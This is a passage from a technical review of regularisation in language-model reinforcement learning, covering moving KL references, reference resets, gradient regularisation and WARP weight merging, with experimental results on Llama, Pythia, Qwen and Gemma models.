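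Gorbatovski and colleagues move the reference because of how DPO weights its training pairs. The weight on each pair's gradient depends on a margin, which is β times how much more the policy favours the preferred answer than the reference does. At a margin of zero the weight is half its maximum, and at a margin of 3 it is 5%. The curvature of the loss also shrinks. DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answers along with the rejected ones, and Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that a run that starts doing this gets stuck once the curvature is gone. Moving the reference brings the margins back toward zero.

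In one experiment, Llama 3 8B was trained on a standard preference data set and evaluated on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2. The supervised model it started from scored 8.5%.

| Method | Fixed reference | Soft update, μ = 0.8 | Hard update, every 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |

The gains for DPO and IPO are large, but the fixed-reference scores come from another team. Gorbatovski and colleagues replicated that team's set-up. DPO gained only about three points when they started from the already aligned Llama 3 Instruct model.

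A soft update with μ = 0.8 leaves the reference little more than one step behind the policy. The margins then stay close to zero, so every preference pair keeps contributing to the gradient at about half its maximum weight, however well the policy has learned it. The reference therefore barely anchors the policy, and the good Llama scores suggest that ordinary DPO was limiting the policy.

Updating the reference model quickly hurt the smaller Pythia models. GPT-4 compared 500 summaries of Reddit posts from a 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained with μ = 0.8 against those from ordinary DPO, and preferred ordinary DPO 75% of the time. With better settings (μ = 0.6 or τ = 512), TR-DPO won 8 of 12 comparisons over three model sizes and two tasks. The right update rate depends on the model and the data, and the experiments give no rule for choosing it.

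Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted quality against KL from the original supervised model, with quality measured by GPT-4's ratings of answers to 150 provocative prompts. At low KL, the fixed and moving references gave similar quality. As KL grew, quality began to fall under the fixed reference but kept improving for longer under a moving one. Varying β did not remove this difference. If the result holds up, a moving reference differs from an ordinary KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues found did not change the curve of true quality against KL.

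### Moving the reference in reinforcement learning

Most of the recent work on moving references is about reasoning models, which write long chains of thought and get a reward when a program confirms their answer. Much of it uses GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, instead of using a value function.

ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs, periodically resets the reference model. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), its developers said that the penalty against a fixed reference can come to dominate the loss and slow the policy's updates. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a separate NVIDIA report by many of ProRL's developers, describes a recipe of this kind in detail.

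They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained it on maths, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. The penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001). Training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU hours. When validation scores dropped or stopped rising, they replaced the reference model with a copy of a recent policy and cleared the optimiser's state (the running averages of past gradients that it uses to scale each update).

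The first run's score on Codeforces programming problems fell sharply when the run was extended without a reset. After a reset, the second run kept improving with the same settings. Accuracy over the whole recipe rose by about 15 points on maths and 14 on coding. But the later runs also changed the data, the reward and the number of answers per prompt, and every reset both replaced the reference model and cleared the optimiser. These experiments therefore can't separate the contribution of the reference from that of the optimiser.

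Zhang and Ba tested the EMA reference more cleanly. They trained the same distilled model on 40,000 maths problems. Its average accuracy over six maths test sets was 43.0% before reinforcement learning, 50.3% after ordinary GRPO and 52.8% with an EMA reference. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine, and its average over seven test sets was 31.2% with GRPO and 34.8% with the EMA reference.

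Changing how the KL is computed gave a larger gain. The original version compares the probabilities of whole answers, so it penalizes each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it, which can number in the thousands in a long chain of thought. GRPO penalizes each token only for its own divergence, but estimates this from the single token the policy sampled. Zhang and Ba compute the divergence over the 32 most likely tokens at each position and estimate the rest from one extra sample. This raised the search model from 34.8% to 42.3%.

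They argue that whole-answer KL is unsuitable for long reasoning, and point to WARP, which combines this penalty with an EMA reference and reached only 10.6% on the search task. WARP may also have scored so low because the settings, designed for short answers and a learned reward, suited it badly.

Their recommended EMA reference moves 1% of the way toward the current policy every ten steps, which leaves it about 1,000 steps behind. After 1,000 steps, 37% of its weight still comes from θ0. On a run of that length, it acts more like a gradually weakening anchor to θ0 than purely a limit on how fast the policy changes.

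The reference moves fastest when it is the policy that wrote the current batch of answers. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains models from scratch and includes a GRPO baseline that penalises divergence from that policy. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed when reward came only at the end of a task, and its errors increased as training went on. Because there was no pre-trained model to preserve, the penalty can only have helped by limiting how far each batch moved the policy. Zhang and Ba also needed a small penalty to prevent collapse when they updated all the weights of their pre-trained models.

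### A controlled test with a learned reward

Ackermann and colleagues compared resets with a fixed penalty on TL;DR, a Reddit summarisation task where the reward can be hacked. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries to train a smaller reward model, then judged the policy's summaries against reference summaries.

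They used GRPO, reset the reference model every 200 steps in the reset runs, and tuned the penalty coefficient β separately for each method. On the smallest Pythia model, they searched for β between 0.03 and 0.08 with a fixed reference model and between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets, so the reset runs used a much stronger penalty. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summary.

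| Model | Before RL | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets gained 16 points on both Pythia 1B and the smaller Qwen model, 8 on Pythia 2.8B, and nothing on the larger Qwen model, where the fixed penalty was already doing well. TR-DPO was about level with DPO on all four models, a much weaker result than Gorbatovski and colleagues reported.

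They then ran the comparisons suggested by the β/i formula on Pythia 1B. No fixed β matched the resets on a plot of gold score against KL from the initial model. Weakening the penalty to β/i in round i, with the initial model kept as the reference, did better than a fixed β but still fell short of the resets.

In another comparison, they set a fixed penalty of 0.06 against resets at 0.3. After 1,200 steps the two policies earned similar scores from the reward model they were trained on, but the gold score was clearly higher with resets. (By the formula, the optima coincide after five rounds, which is 1,000 steps. At 1,200 steps the resets amount to a slightly weaker penalty, so they had more freedom to exploit the reward model and still did better.)

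The advantage disappeared on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. Resets scored 17.4% against 16.9% for a fixed penalty on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 27.1% against 27.6% at 1.5 billion, and 49.2% against 52.8% at 3 billion. At 1.5 billion, Ackermann and colleagues ran the whole pipeline three times, including training the supervised model and the reward model. Resets scored 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%, and the fixed penalty scored 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, so the averages are nearly identical.

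These runs were also short, at 500 or 1,000 steps with early stopping. With a reset every 200 steps, a 500-step run has time for only two. So AlpacaFarm may be a poor test of a method whose benefits build up over many resets. Still, a team with a similar budget should not expect the TL;DR gains.

### Why might resets help?

Ackermann and colleagues think that resets lead to flatter optima, where small changes to the weights barely lower the reward. They suggest that reward hacking tends to exploit sharp peaks, where the reward model scores one answer far higher than others that are nearly the same.

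In a Pythia 1B run, the reward rose quickly at the start of each round and the gradient became large. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's error on the policy's own summaries all shrank. The next round then began in a region where the reward model was more accurate. In line with this, longer rounds gave better results, although rounds of 400 steps took too much compute.

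The theoretical argument is that keeping the gradient small favours flat optima in weight space, and that at such an optimum, small changes to the policy's answers also leave the reward nearly unchanged. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, then a large difference between their scores must reflect an error in the reward model. Suppose two similar answers have true rewards that differ by at most 0.2 but reward model scores that differ by 2. If a tenth of the pairs that the policy writes are like this, the paper's bound implies that the reward model's average loss is at least 0.022 nats higher than that of a perfect one.

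The proof assumes a policy whose answers are points in a continuous space with normally distributed noise, which doesn't describe a language model. It also needs a measure of distance between answers such that the true reward changes gradually with distance. That is plausible for summaries, since a light paraphrase is about as good as the original, but doubtful for maths, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and that the argument covers only sharp errors. A reward model that scores every long answer too highly has a broad, flat error, and a preference for flat optima could lead a policy to it.

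Huang and colleagues explain resets in terms of what they call coverage, which is how often the policy writes the best available answer. Their explanation does not depend on a fault in the reward. Training can only reinforce answers the policy writes, so learning stalls if the best answer becomes very rare.

This can happen even while the average reward rises. Suppose a policy gives the best answer (reward 1) a sixth of the time, a decent one (reward 0.9) half the time and a bad one (reward 0) a third of the time, for an average reward of about 0.62. The basic reinforcement learning update changes each answer's score in proportion to its probability multiplied by its reward minus the average. The decent answer's score therefore rises 2.2 times as fast as the best answer's, because the policy gives it more often. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the best answer starts with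 a probability of at least a sixth and then becomes exponentially rare, so that recovery takes exponentially many steps.

A penalty against the initial model does not prevent the policy from losing the best answer. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the best reward, and a weak penalty has a noticeable effect only after the best answer has nearly vanished. Resetting the reference model allows a strong penalty in every round, so the policy stays close to a model that still writes the best answer, and the small improvements add up. Huang and colleagues prove that after T rounds the reward is within β·ln(2C)/T of the best possible, where C is the average number of answers the initial model needs to produce a best one. With C = 6 and β = 1, 25 rounds bring the policy within 0.1 of the best possible reward on a scale of 0 to 1.

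The guarantee requires every round to end very close to its own optimum. In this example, the theorem's formula allows an error of only about a millionth of a nat, which real training is unlikely to achieve. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so real runs may tolerate much larger errors. The results on complete algorithms, such as a simplified PPO, also assume that training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features. The stalling result holds for specially constructed problems, and we don't know how often language models run into something similar.

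The two theories fit different parts of the evidence. On TL;DR, resets gave about the same training reward as a weaker penalty would have, but raised the gold score. The flatness theory can explain why only the gold score would rise, but the coverage theory can't, because it assumes the reward is correct. The AlpacaFarm results fit the flatness theory less well. Of the three repeated runs, resets beat the fixed penalty only in the one with the most accurate reward model. If resets helped mainly by steering the policy away from the reward model's errors, they should have helped most where the reward model was worst. Coverage is the more natural explanation for tasks with checkable answers, where the reward can hardly be wrong.

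In the TL;DR experiments, weakening the penalty did not work as well as resetting the reference model. This counts against the explanation given for ProRL, that resets only stop the penalty from overwhelming the reward. However, the TL;DR experiments used a learned reward, while ProRL trains on checkable answers. Ackermann and colleagues also argue that Gorbatovski and colleagues' explanation for DPO does not apply to GRPO, which trains on the policy's own answers and so does not push down the probability of preferred answers as DPO does.

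### Penalising the gradient instead

If flatness is what helps, training can aim for it directly. Ackermann and colleagues drop the reference model altogether and maximise

J − γ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. They call this gradient regularisation. Differentiating the squared norm exactly would be expensive, so they estimate it at each step:

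1. Compute the gradient on a batch of the policy's answers.
2. Move the weights a tiny distance along that gradient, leaving the embedding and output layers alone.
3. Compute the gradient again on the same answers.
4. Restore the weights, and use the difference between the two gradients to correct the update.

The extra pass adds little to the running time. On eight GPUs in one maths experiment, an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

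On AlpacaFarm, gradient regularisation scored 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% at the three model sizes, beating the fixed penalty and the resets at every size. On GSM8K's school maths problems, where a rule checked the answers, it reached 56.2% at 0.5 billion parameters and 75.7% at 1.5 billion, about three to four points more than training with no penalty. The gap was largest when a language model judged the answers, with gradient regularisation reaching 41.0% and 67.8%, against 24.2% and 55.5% for the KL penalty.

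Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength β of either penalty on maths, and doing so might have narrowed the gap. They did tune both on AlpacaFarm.

Gradient regularisation also seems to help with harder questions. On the hardest group of questions in the MATH benchmark, training without any penalty raised accuracy from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, but accuracy then slipped to 14.3%. With gradient regularisation, it rose to 16.2% and stayed there.

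The method is an incomplete replacement for an anchor because nothing in it refers to the initial model. A policy can reach a flat optimum and still lose skills that the reward does not measure. The published scores are win rates and accuracies on the trained tasks, which would not reveal a loss of translation or programming ability. InstructGPT lost skills of this kind, and its reward model was not trained to penalise such losses.

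### What developers do now

The penalty's reference model also matters when reading accounts of how companies train their models. The Kimi team, for example, kept a penalty, but Huang and colleagues point out that it measures divergence from the most recent policy, not the initial model.

| Model | KL penalty | Reference model | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | Dropped for rule-based rewards | None | Ackermann and colleagues |
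| Olmo 3 | Dropped for rule-based rewards | None | Ackermann and colleagues |
| Kimi K1.5 and K2 | Built into the loss | Most recent policy | Huang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek's GRPO models | Kept | Reset periodically | Huang and colleagues |
| NVIDIA's 1.5B reasoning model | Kept, β = 0.0001 | Reset when progress stalls | *Scaling Up RL* |

Kimi's loss trains the policy, without a separate penalty term, so that β times the log of the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference's probability equals the answer's reward minus the average reward. An answer that scores one point above average should therefore become e^(1/β) times as likely as under the reference. The loss aims for roughly the same optimum as one round of penalised training. Two methods from 2026, OAPL and KARL, use the same kind of loss, and some versions also take the latest policy as the reference.

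None of the models in the table trained throughout with a penalty against its initial model. Their developers used either no penalty or one that limits how fast the policy moves. This suits tasks where a program can check the answer and developers may want the model to move far from its starting point. According to *Scaling Up RL*, though, dropping the penalty seems to suit base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, while a model that already reasons well benefits from keeping a small one.

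## How does WARP combine averaging, merging and interpolation?

WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies), developed by Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind, has three stages. It first trains several policies at once, and it also moves the KL penalty's reference model during training, separately for each policy. It then merges the policies into one and interpolates the merged policy part of the way back to where training started. The process repeats from that point. WARP takes far more compute than Elastic Reset or one-off interpolation. It is also the weight-based method with the clearest record of industrial use, because Google has used at least parts of it in its open Gemma models.

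### One iteration, step by step

WARP needs the initial model θ0, a reward model and a set of prompts. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Copy the starting weights M times and train each copy separately with reinforcement learning. Each run has its own EMA reference, with update share μ, which begins at the starting weights.
2. Subtract the starting weights from each trained policy, which gives M update vectors. Merge them into one by spherical interpolation, separately for each layer of the network.
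3. Interpolate between the starting weights (α = 0) and the merged policy (α = 1), usually stopping at α = 0.3.
4. Use the result as the starting weights of the next iteration.

After the last iteration, an engineer can vary α to interpolate between θ0 and the final merged policy, then keep the model with the best balance of reward and drift.

Ramé and colleagues train with a variant of REINFORCE, which changes the log probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its penalised reward. They chose it over PPO because earlier studies had found that it gave a better trade-off between reward and drift. The runs differ only in the order in which they see the prompts, which was enough to produce different policies.

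From the second iteration on, nothing in the training pulls the policy toward θ0, because each run's reference begins at the new starting point and step 3 interpolates back only toward that point. WARP's starting point moves further from θ0 with each iteration, whereas Elastic Reset repeatedly returns its average to θ0. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the merged updates of the first two iterations, the third begins at θ0 + 0.3Δ₁ + 0.3Δ₂. The factor of 0.3 therefore works like a learning rate, as in DiLoCo, where separate groups of machines train copies of a model and periodically combine their updates. Ramé and colleagues also tried interpolating toward θ0 in later iterations and got a similar frontier.

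### Linear and spherical merging

Suppose two runs end with update vectors δ₁ and δ₂, with an angle Ω between them. The two ways of merging them are

linear: (1−λ)δ₁ + λδ₂

spherical: [sin((1−λ)Ω)/sin Ω]·δ₁ + [sin(λΩ)/sin Ω]·δ₂

where λ is the second run's share. Now let the updates have the same length l and lie at right angles, and set λ = 0.5. The linear average is (δ₁ + δ₂)/2. Its squared length is (l² + l²)/4 = l²/2, so its length is about 0.71l. In the spherical formula each update gets a weight of sin 45°/sin 90°, or about 0.71. The squared length is then 0.5l² + 0.5l² = l², and the merged update is as long as the originals. The spherical merge preserves the length at any angle, provided the two updates are equally long.

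At λ = 0.5, linear and spherical merging produce updates in the same direction, but the spherical one is longer by a factor of 1/cos(Ω/2), which is 1.41 when the two policies' updates are at right angles. In that case, spherical merging amounts to averaging the two policies and then extrapolating to α = 1.41, much as Zheng and colleagues extrapolated finished chat models.

Under the local rule, averaging two runs that each gained one unit of reward keeps a gain of one unit and, if the runs change the model's outputs in unrelated ways, halves the KL. Stretching the average back to full length multiplies the reward gain by 1.41 and doubles the KL, back to the level of a single run.

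The table extends this calculation to five runs, with all values relative to one run. The calculation assumes that the runs' updates are equally long, at right angles to each other, and unrelated in their effects on the outputs.

| Runs merged | Linear: length | Linear: reward gain | Linear: KL | Spherical: length | Spherical: reward gain | Spherical: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
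| 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.19 | 1 |

The gain for five runs is slightly below √5 (2.24) because the spherical formula handles only two updates at a time. Ramé and colleagues merge the first two, then merge the result with the third at λ = 1/3, and so on. They call this procedure "certainly suboptimal". With five updates at right angles, the first two get weights of 0.54 each and the last gets 0.31. Under the local rule, this unevenness reduces the reward gain by only 2%.

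The measurements on Gemma 7B followed this pattern. Linear averaging lowered KL and had less effect on reward, and adding more runs mostly lowered KL further. Spherical merging raised the reward above that of either policy and raised KL slightly. When Ramé and colleagues extended both kinds of merged update as far as α = 2, the frontiers were similar at low KL, but the spherical one was better at high KL. For two runs, the geometry predicts almost no difference, so the gap must come from variation between layers, breakdown of the small-update approximation, or noise.

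Spherical merging is also more convenient, because a given α scales the update by the same amount however many runs are merged. Linearly averaging five runs with α = 0.3 gives an update only about 0.13 times as long as a single run's, so the engineer would have to retune α whenever the number of runs changed.

Merging improves the frontier only if some of the KL in the separate runs comes from changes that don't increase reward. If both runs had reached the optimum of the same penalised objective, they would have the same output distribution. Averaging them would then change nothing, and extrapolating the average away from the initial weights would only move it further along the same frontier.

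### Why the updates are at right angles

Ramé and colleagues measured the angle between the updates from two reinforcement learning runs in each of Gemma 7B's 28 layers. The angle was typically close to 90°, and the updates were about equal in length. In earlier work on supervised fine-tuning, the angles were usually between 40° and 80°. Ramé and colleagues suspect the angles differ because a policy in reinforcement learning trains on its own answers, while supervised runs all imitate the same ones.

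Random noise would also produce right angles, because two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular. Each run may therefore be mostly random movement, plus a small shared movement that raises the reward, and averaging would cancel much of the randomness. This would explain why averaging four checkpoints from one run (steps 6,000, 7,000, 8,000 and 9,000) did not help. Those checkpoints share all the random movement of the first 6,000 steps, so averaging cannot remove it.

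A formula from work on supervised fine-tuning sets α = 2cos Ω/(1 + cos Ω), which gives 0.67 when the updates are 60° apart and zero when they are 90° apart. A value of zero would erase everything the policies had learned. Ramé and colleagues tried the formula and it failed. Their policies had clearly learned to earn reward, so weight changes at right angles do not mean that the policies have nothing in common.

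*PoEM* (2026) supports this. It uses reinforcement learning to train policies from one shared model, each on a different reward. The weight updates are nearly orthogonal, but the changes in the log probabilities of answers span only a few directions, often fewer than there are rewards. If WARP's runs overlap like this in output space, the KL columns in the table are too optimistic. In the extreme case, where two updates have identical effects on the output, spherical merging would double the KL. Ramé and colleagues saw only a slight increase, so the overlap was probably modest in their runs.

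The angle between the full weight vectors θ₁ and θ₂, by contrast, was close to zero, because the updates are much smaller than the weights. Spherical interpolation between nearly parallel vectors is practically the same as linear interpolation, so when Ramé and colleagues applied the spherical formula to the full weights, the results matched ordinary averaging. A reimplementation of WARP has to subtract the starting weights first, or the merge will silently become practically linear.

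### What each stage added on Gemma 7B

The experiments train Gemma 7B to be a better conversational assistant. Each run takes 9,000 steps with 128 answers per step and β = 0.1, and uses the largest reward model available to the team. The reward scores here are negative, and higher is better.

The first experiment compared a fixed reference with an EMA reference. With a fixed reference and β = 0.1, the reward quickly stalled around −0.62. At β = 0.01, the policy matched the EMA run at low KL but stalled around −0.46. With no penalty, the reward rose quickly, but KL reached 200 nats, the level at which the team stopped a run, within about 1,000 steps. The EMA reference at β = 0.1 avoided both the early stall and the rapid growth in KL, and it gave the best reward-KL frontier.

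Ramé and colleagues explain this as a penalty that starts strict and gradually relaxes. With μ = 0.01, it relaxes early, because θ0 makes up 37% of the reference after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. For most of a 9,000-step run, the penalty therefore only limits how fast the policy moves. The comparison also doesn't include a run with a fixed reference and a β that decreases over time. Ackermann and colleagues later tested such a schedule against reference resets and found that it accounted for some but not all of the benefit.

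The value of μ is uncertain. The paper gives 0.1 in its account of this experiment but 0.01 in its description of the method, its general settings and its tuning experiments. A value of 0.1 would put the reference about 10 steps behind the policy, instead of about 100. The smaller value is probably right, since Ramé and colleagues write that they set μ at the start of the project and never changed it. They also tried halving μ to 0.005 and doubling β to 0.2. The two changes had similar effects, improving the frontier a little and slowing training. The formula from Zhang and Ba predicts this similarity, because how much the policy slows down depends on β/μ.

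WARP's second stage merged two policies that had each trained for 9,000 steps. The reward was highest when the two were weighted equally, so there was no sign of the barriers that Juneja and colleagues found between some fine-tuned text classifiers.

The third stage moves this merged policy back toward the initial model. At every α tested, the interpolated policies lay above the reward–drift curves of the two training runs, so interpolation beat stopping either run early. Most of this gain depended on the merge, since interpolating a single unmerged policy helped much less. This suggests that one-off interpolation would do little for a team that can do only one run. Longer training helped even when the gowas little drift, because a long run with a small α beat a short run. Merging five policies gave a better frontier than merging fewer, and the result held across five repeats.

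### Repeating the process

Ramé and colleagues then ran five iterations with two policies each. The runs lasted 9,000 steps in the first iteration, 7,000 in the second and third, and 5,000 in the last two. The frontier improved with each iteration, but by less each time.

Starting the second iteration from an interpolation with α = 0.5 worked better at high KL, while α = 0.3 worked better below about 65 nats. Merging all four policies, two from each starting point, beat both but took twice as much training. The interpolation step should probably be small when many iterations remain and larger when only one is left.

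To check quality without relying on the training reward, the WARP paper compared the models' answers on held-out prompts with those of three open models from the French company Mistral. The judge that rated each pair was probably a language model, since the paper cites work on using language models as judges. An answer scored 0.5 if it was slightly better, 1 if better and 1.5 if much better, with negative scores for worse answers and zero for ties. The step counts in the table are totals across all runs.

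| Policy | Total RL steps | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.0 release | not given | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 7B 1.1 release | not given | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run, EMA reference | 9,000 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, 1 iteration | 18,000 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, 2 iterations | 32,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
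| WARP, 3 iterations | 46,000 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, 4 iterations | 56,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, 5 iterations | 66,000 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The EMA run on its own only matched Google's existing release. Three iterations of WARP raised the score against Mixtral from 0.07 to 0.18, equivalent to about one prompt in five changing from a tie to a slight win. More than half of that gain came from the first iteration.

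After the third iteration the judge's preference scores stopped rising, but the reward model's frontier kept improving. Gao and colleagues found this pattern when a policy over-optimises a learned reward, although here the judge's scores did not clearly fall.

The paper also compares the policy after three iterations with Gemma 1.1 on six benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP, 3 iterations |
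|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Short programs | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed hard questions | 53.1 | 58.8 |

### How much of the gain is due to WARP?

The benchmark table compares the WARP model with Gemma 1.1, which Google trained separately, possibly with different data, reward model and settings. The gain of 11 points on GSM8K is far too large to be sampling error, but any of these differences could have caused it. The gap on HumanEval is about five problems, so it could easily be chance. The table also omits θ0, the model from which the WARP runs started. One purpose of WARP is to protect what a model learned before reinforcement learning, and only a comparison with θ0 could show whether it did. Measuring θ0 on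 the same benchmarks would have taken little compute.

The preference table does include a controlled baseline, the single run with an EMA reference, but that run trained for 9,000 steps and the best WARP policy for 46,000. Longer training improved the results in the merging experiments, so a single run of 46,000 steps might have closed some of the gap. If merging helps mostly by cancelling noise, a single run with larger batches might also have achieved much of the benefit. Ramé and colleagues test neither. They acknowledge that WARP needs a lot of compute, but they regard this as "a feature rather than a bug", since it lets developers use extra compute after pre-training to improve an assistant. The runs in an iteration can proceed in parallel, so the 46,000 steps take about as long as 23,000 would in sequence.

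Another weakness is that Ramé and colleagues had no independent measure of true quality. They had already used their largest reward model for training, so they could not judge their policies with a larger "gold" reward model, as Gao and colleagues did. They accept that their reward model's scores are reliable only at low KL, so the high-reward end of every frontier is open to doubt. Merging also does not protect against a flaw in the reward model that every run learns to exploit. If two policies both learn to give a certain kind of answer because the reward model scores it highly, the merged policy will probably give it too.

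### Longer and less varied answers

WARP's policies did exploit one such flaw. Reward models tend to prefer long answers, and the policies' answers grew longer as KL rose. Repeating the process made this worse. At the same KL, the third iteration wrote longer answers than the first, so two policies equally far from θ0 in KL can differ greatly in how much they pad their answers.

This makes the preference scores harder to trust, because judges often favour long answers too, and some of the gain between the first and third iterations may just come from longer answers. Length could also explain part of the gain on maths, since a model that writes out its working usually gets more problems right. That would be a real improvement, but not one that required merging.

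To counter the length bias, Ramé and colleagues subtracted 0.0005 from the reward for each unit of length, presumably a token. At that rate, 320 extra tokens lower the reward by 0.16, which is the difference between the two stalled fixed-reference runs (−0.62 and −0.46). The penalty led to much shorter answers. They then merged one policy trained with the penalty and one trained without it, which reduced the length bias and improved the reward–drift frontier. They attribute the improvement to the greater variety between the two policies. This fits the idea that merging works best when the runs make different mistakes, and varying the reward between runs requires no extra compute. However, this was only one experiment with one pair of policies.

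Reinforcement learning also reduces the variety of a single policy's answers. The WARP paper measured this by sampling two answers to the same prompt and scoring their similarity with BLEURT, a neural network that rates how close two texts are in meaning. Similarity rose with KL, both during training and along the interpolation line, so moving back toward the initial model recovers some variety but lowers reward. The paper gives no evidence that a WARP policy is more varied than an ordinary one at the same KL.

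### Who has used WARP since?

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that the team averaged models trained with different hyperparameters, citing WARP, and also averaged the models from each phase of post-training. This averaging is the merging stage of WARP. The report does not mention spherical interpolation, a moving reference or a return toward the initial model.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the model's reinforcement learning is based on "improved versions" of WARP and two other methods: BOND, which trains a policy to imitate best-of-n sampling, and WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models. The rewards included checks on code and maths answers as well as human preferences. Google did not describe the improvements or publish a comparison with and without WARP. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, Gemma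 3 27B scored 118 points higher than Gemma 2 27B. But the two models also differ in their pre-training, their rewards and the larger models they learned from, so the published results don't show what WARP contributed.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers post-training in a short passage, which describes the approach as similar to Gemma 3's with an added mode in which the model reasons before it answers. The passage does not mention WARP. Ramé and Ferret, the first two names on the WARP paper, are both core contributors to Gemma 4, so Google may well still use some version of WARP, but it has not publicly confirmed this.

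There seems to be no independent test of the whole procedure. WARP did poorly in Zhang and Ba's search experiment, but that experiment used only the first stage and so did not test merging or interpolation, the more distinctive parts of the method.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) provides the closest outside evidence on interpolation. It merges the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, which differ by everything Google did after pre-training, a much bigger change than WARP's third stage covers. The table shows results for the 12-billion-parameter model. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence in its answers and how often they are right, so lower is better.

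| Gemma 3 12B | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval (following instructions) | Hardest MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| Spherical merge, α = 0.1 | 43.2% | 0.079 | 20.9% | 23.8% |
| Spherical merge, α = 0.3 | 44.1% | 0.173 | 35.5% | 32.4% |
| Spherical merge, α = 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.0% |
| Instruction-tuned | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% |

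On knowledge questions, the merged models beat both of the models they came from, as the interpolated CLIP models did on images. On the hardest maths problems, the merge at α = 0.5 kept about two thirds of the improvement. For instruction following, the merge kept 3% of the gain at α = 0.1, 28% at α = 0.3 and 49% at α = 0.5, so the share kept was at most proportional to α and well below that at α = 0.1. In the WARP experiments, by contrast, Gemma 7B's reward rose fastest over the first part of the update. A team that chooses α by reward alone could therefore end up with a model that has lost much of its gain in instruction following.

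## Does distance in weights track distance from models of human text?

Resets, averaging and interpolation all keep a policy's weights close to the initial model's. Teams use them to keep the policy's answers close too, to preserve its old skills, and to keep it writing like a person. Closeness in weights could help with one of these aims and not another. Distance in weights predicts output changes well along a single interpolation line but poorly across different training methods. The evidence on whether it tracks distance from human text is mostly indirect.

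### Weight distance and changes in output

In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018), Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording trained an image classifier on small labelled photographs and saved copies during training. For each pair of copies, they computed the distance between the weights and the average distance between the class probabilities the copies gave to the same images.

The distances of the weights and the outputs from their starting points rose together, though the same movement in the weights changed the outputs much more early in training than late. From one epoch (a full pass over the data) to the next, the correlation was negative for most of the run, with the outputs tending to change least when the weights moved furthest. The positive correlation from the starting point is weaker evidence than it looks, because both distances accumulate during training, and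 any two quantities that grow with time will correlate.

Language models show a similar gap. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) used Pythia, a family of models with published checkpoints from throughout pre-training. They estimated the KL between checkpoints from how their log probabilities differed on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of mostly human writing. From step 120,000 to step 130,000, the squared weight distance grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk, but KL grew much more slowly. In the fitted curves, a tenfold increase in steps multiplied the 6.9-billion-parameter model's squared weight distance by about 8 and its KL by about 2. For the 410-million-parameter model, the factors were about 13 and 1.4.

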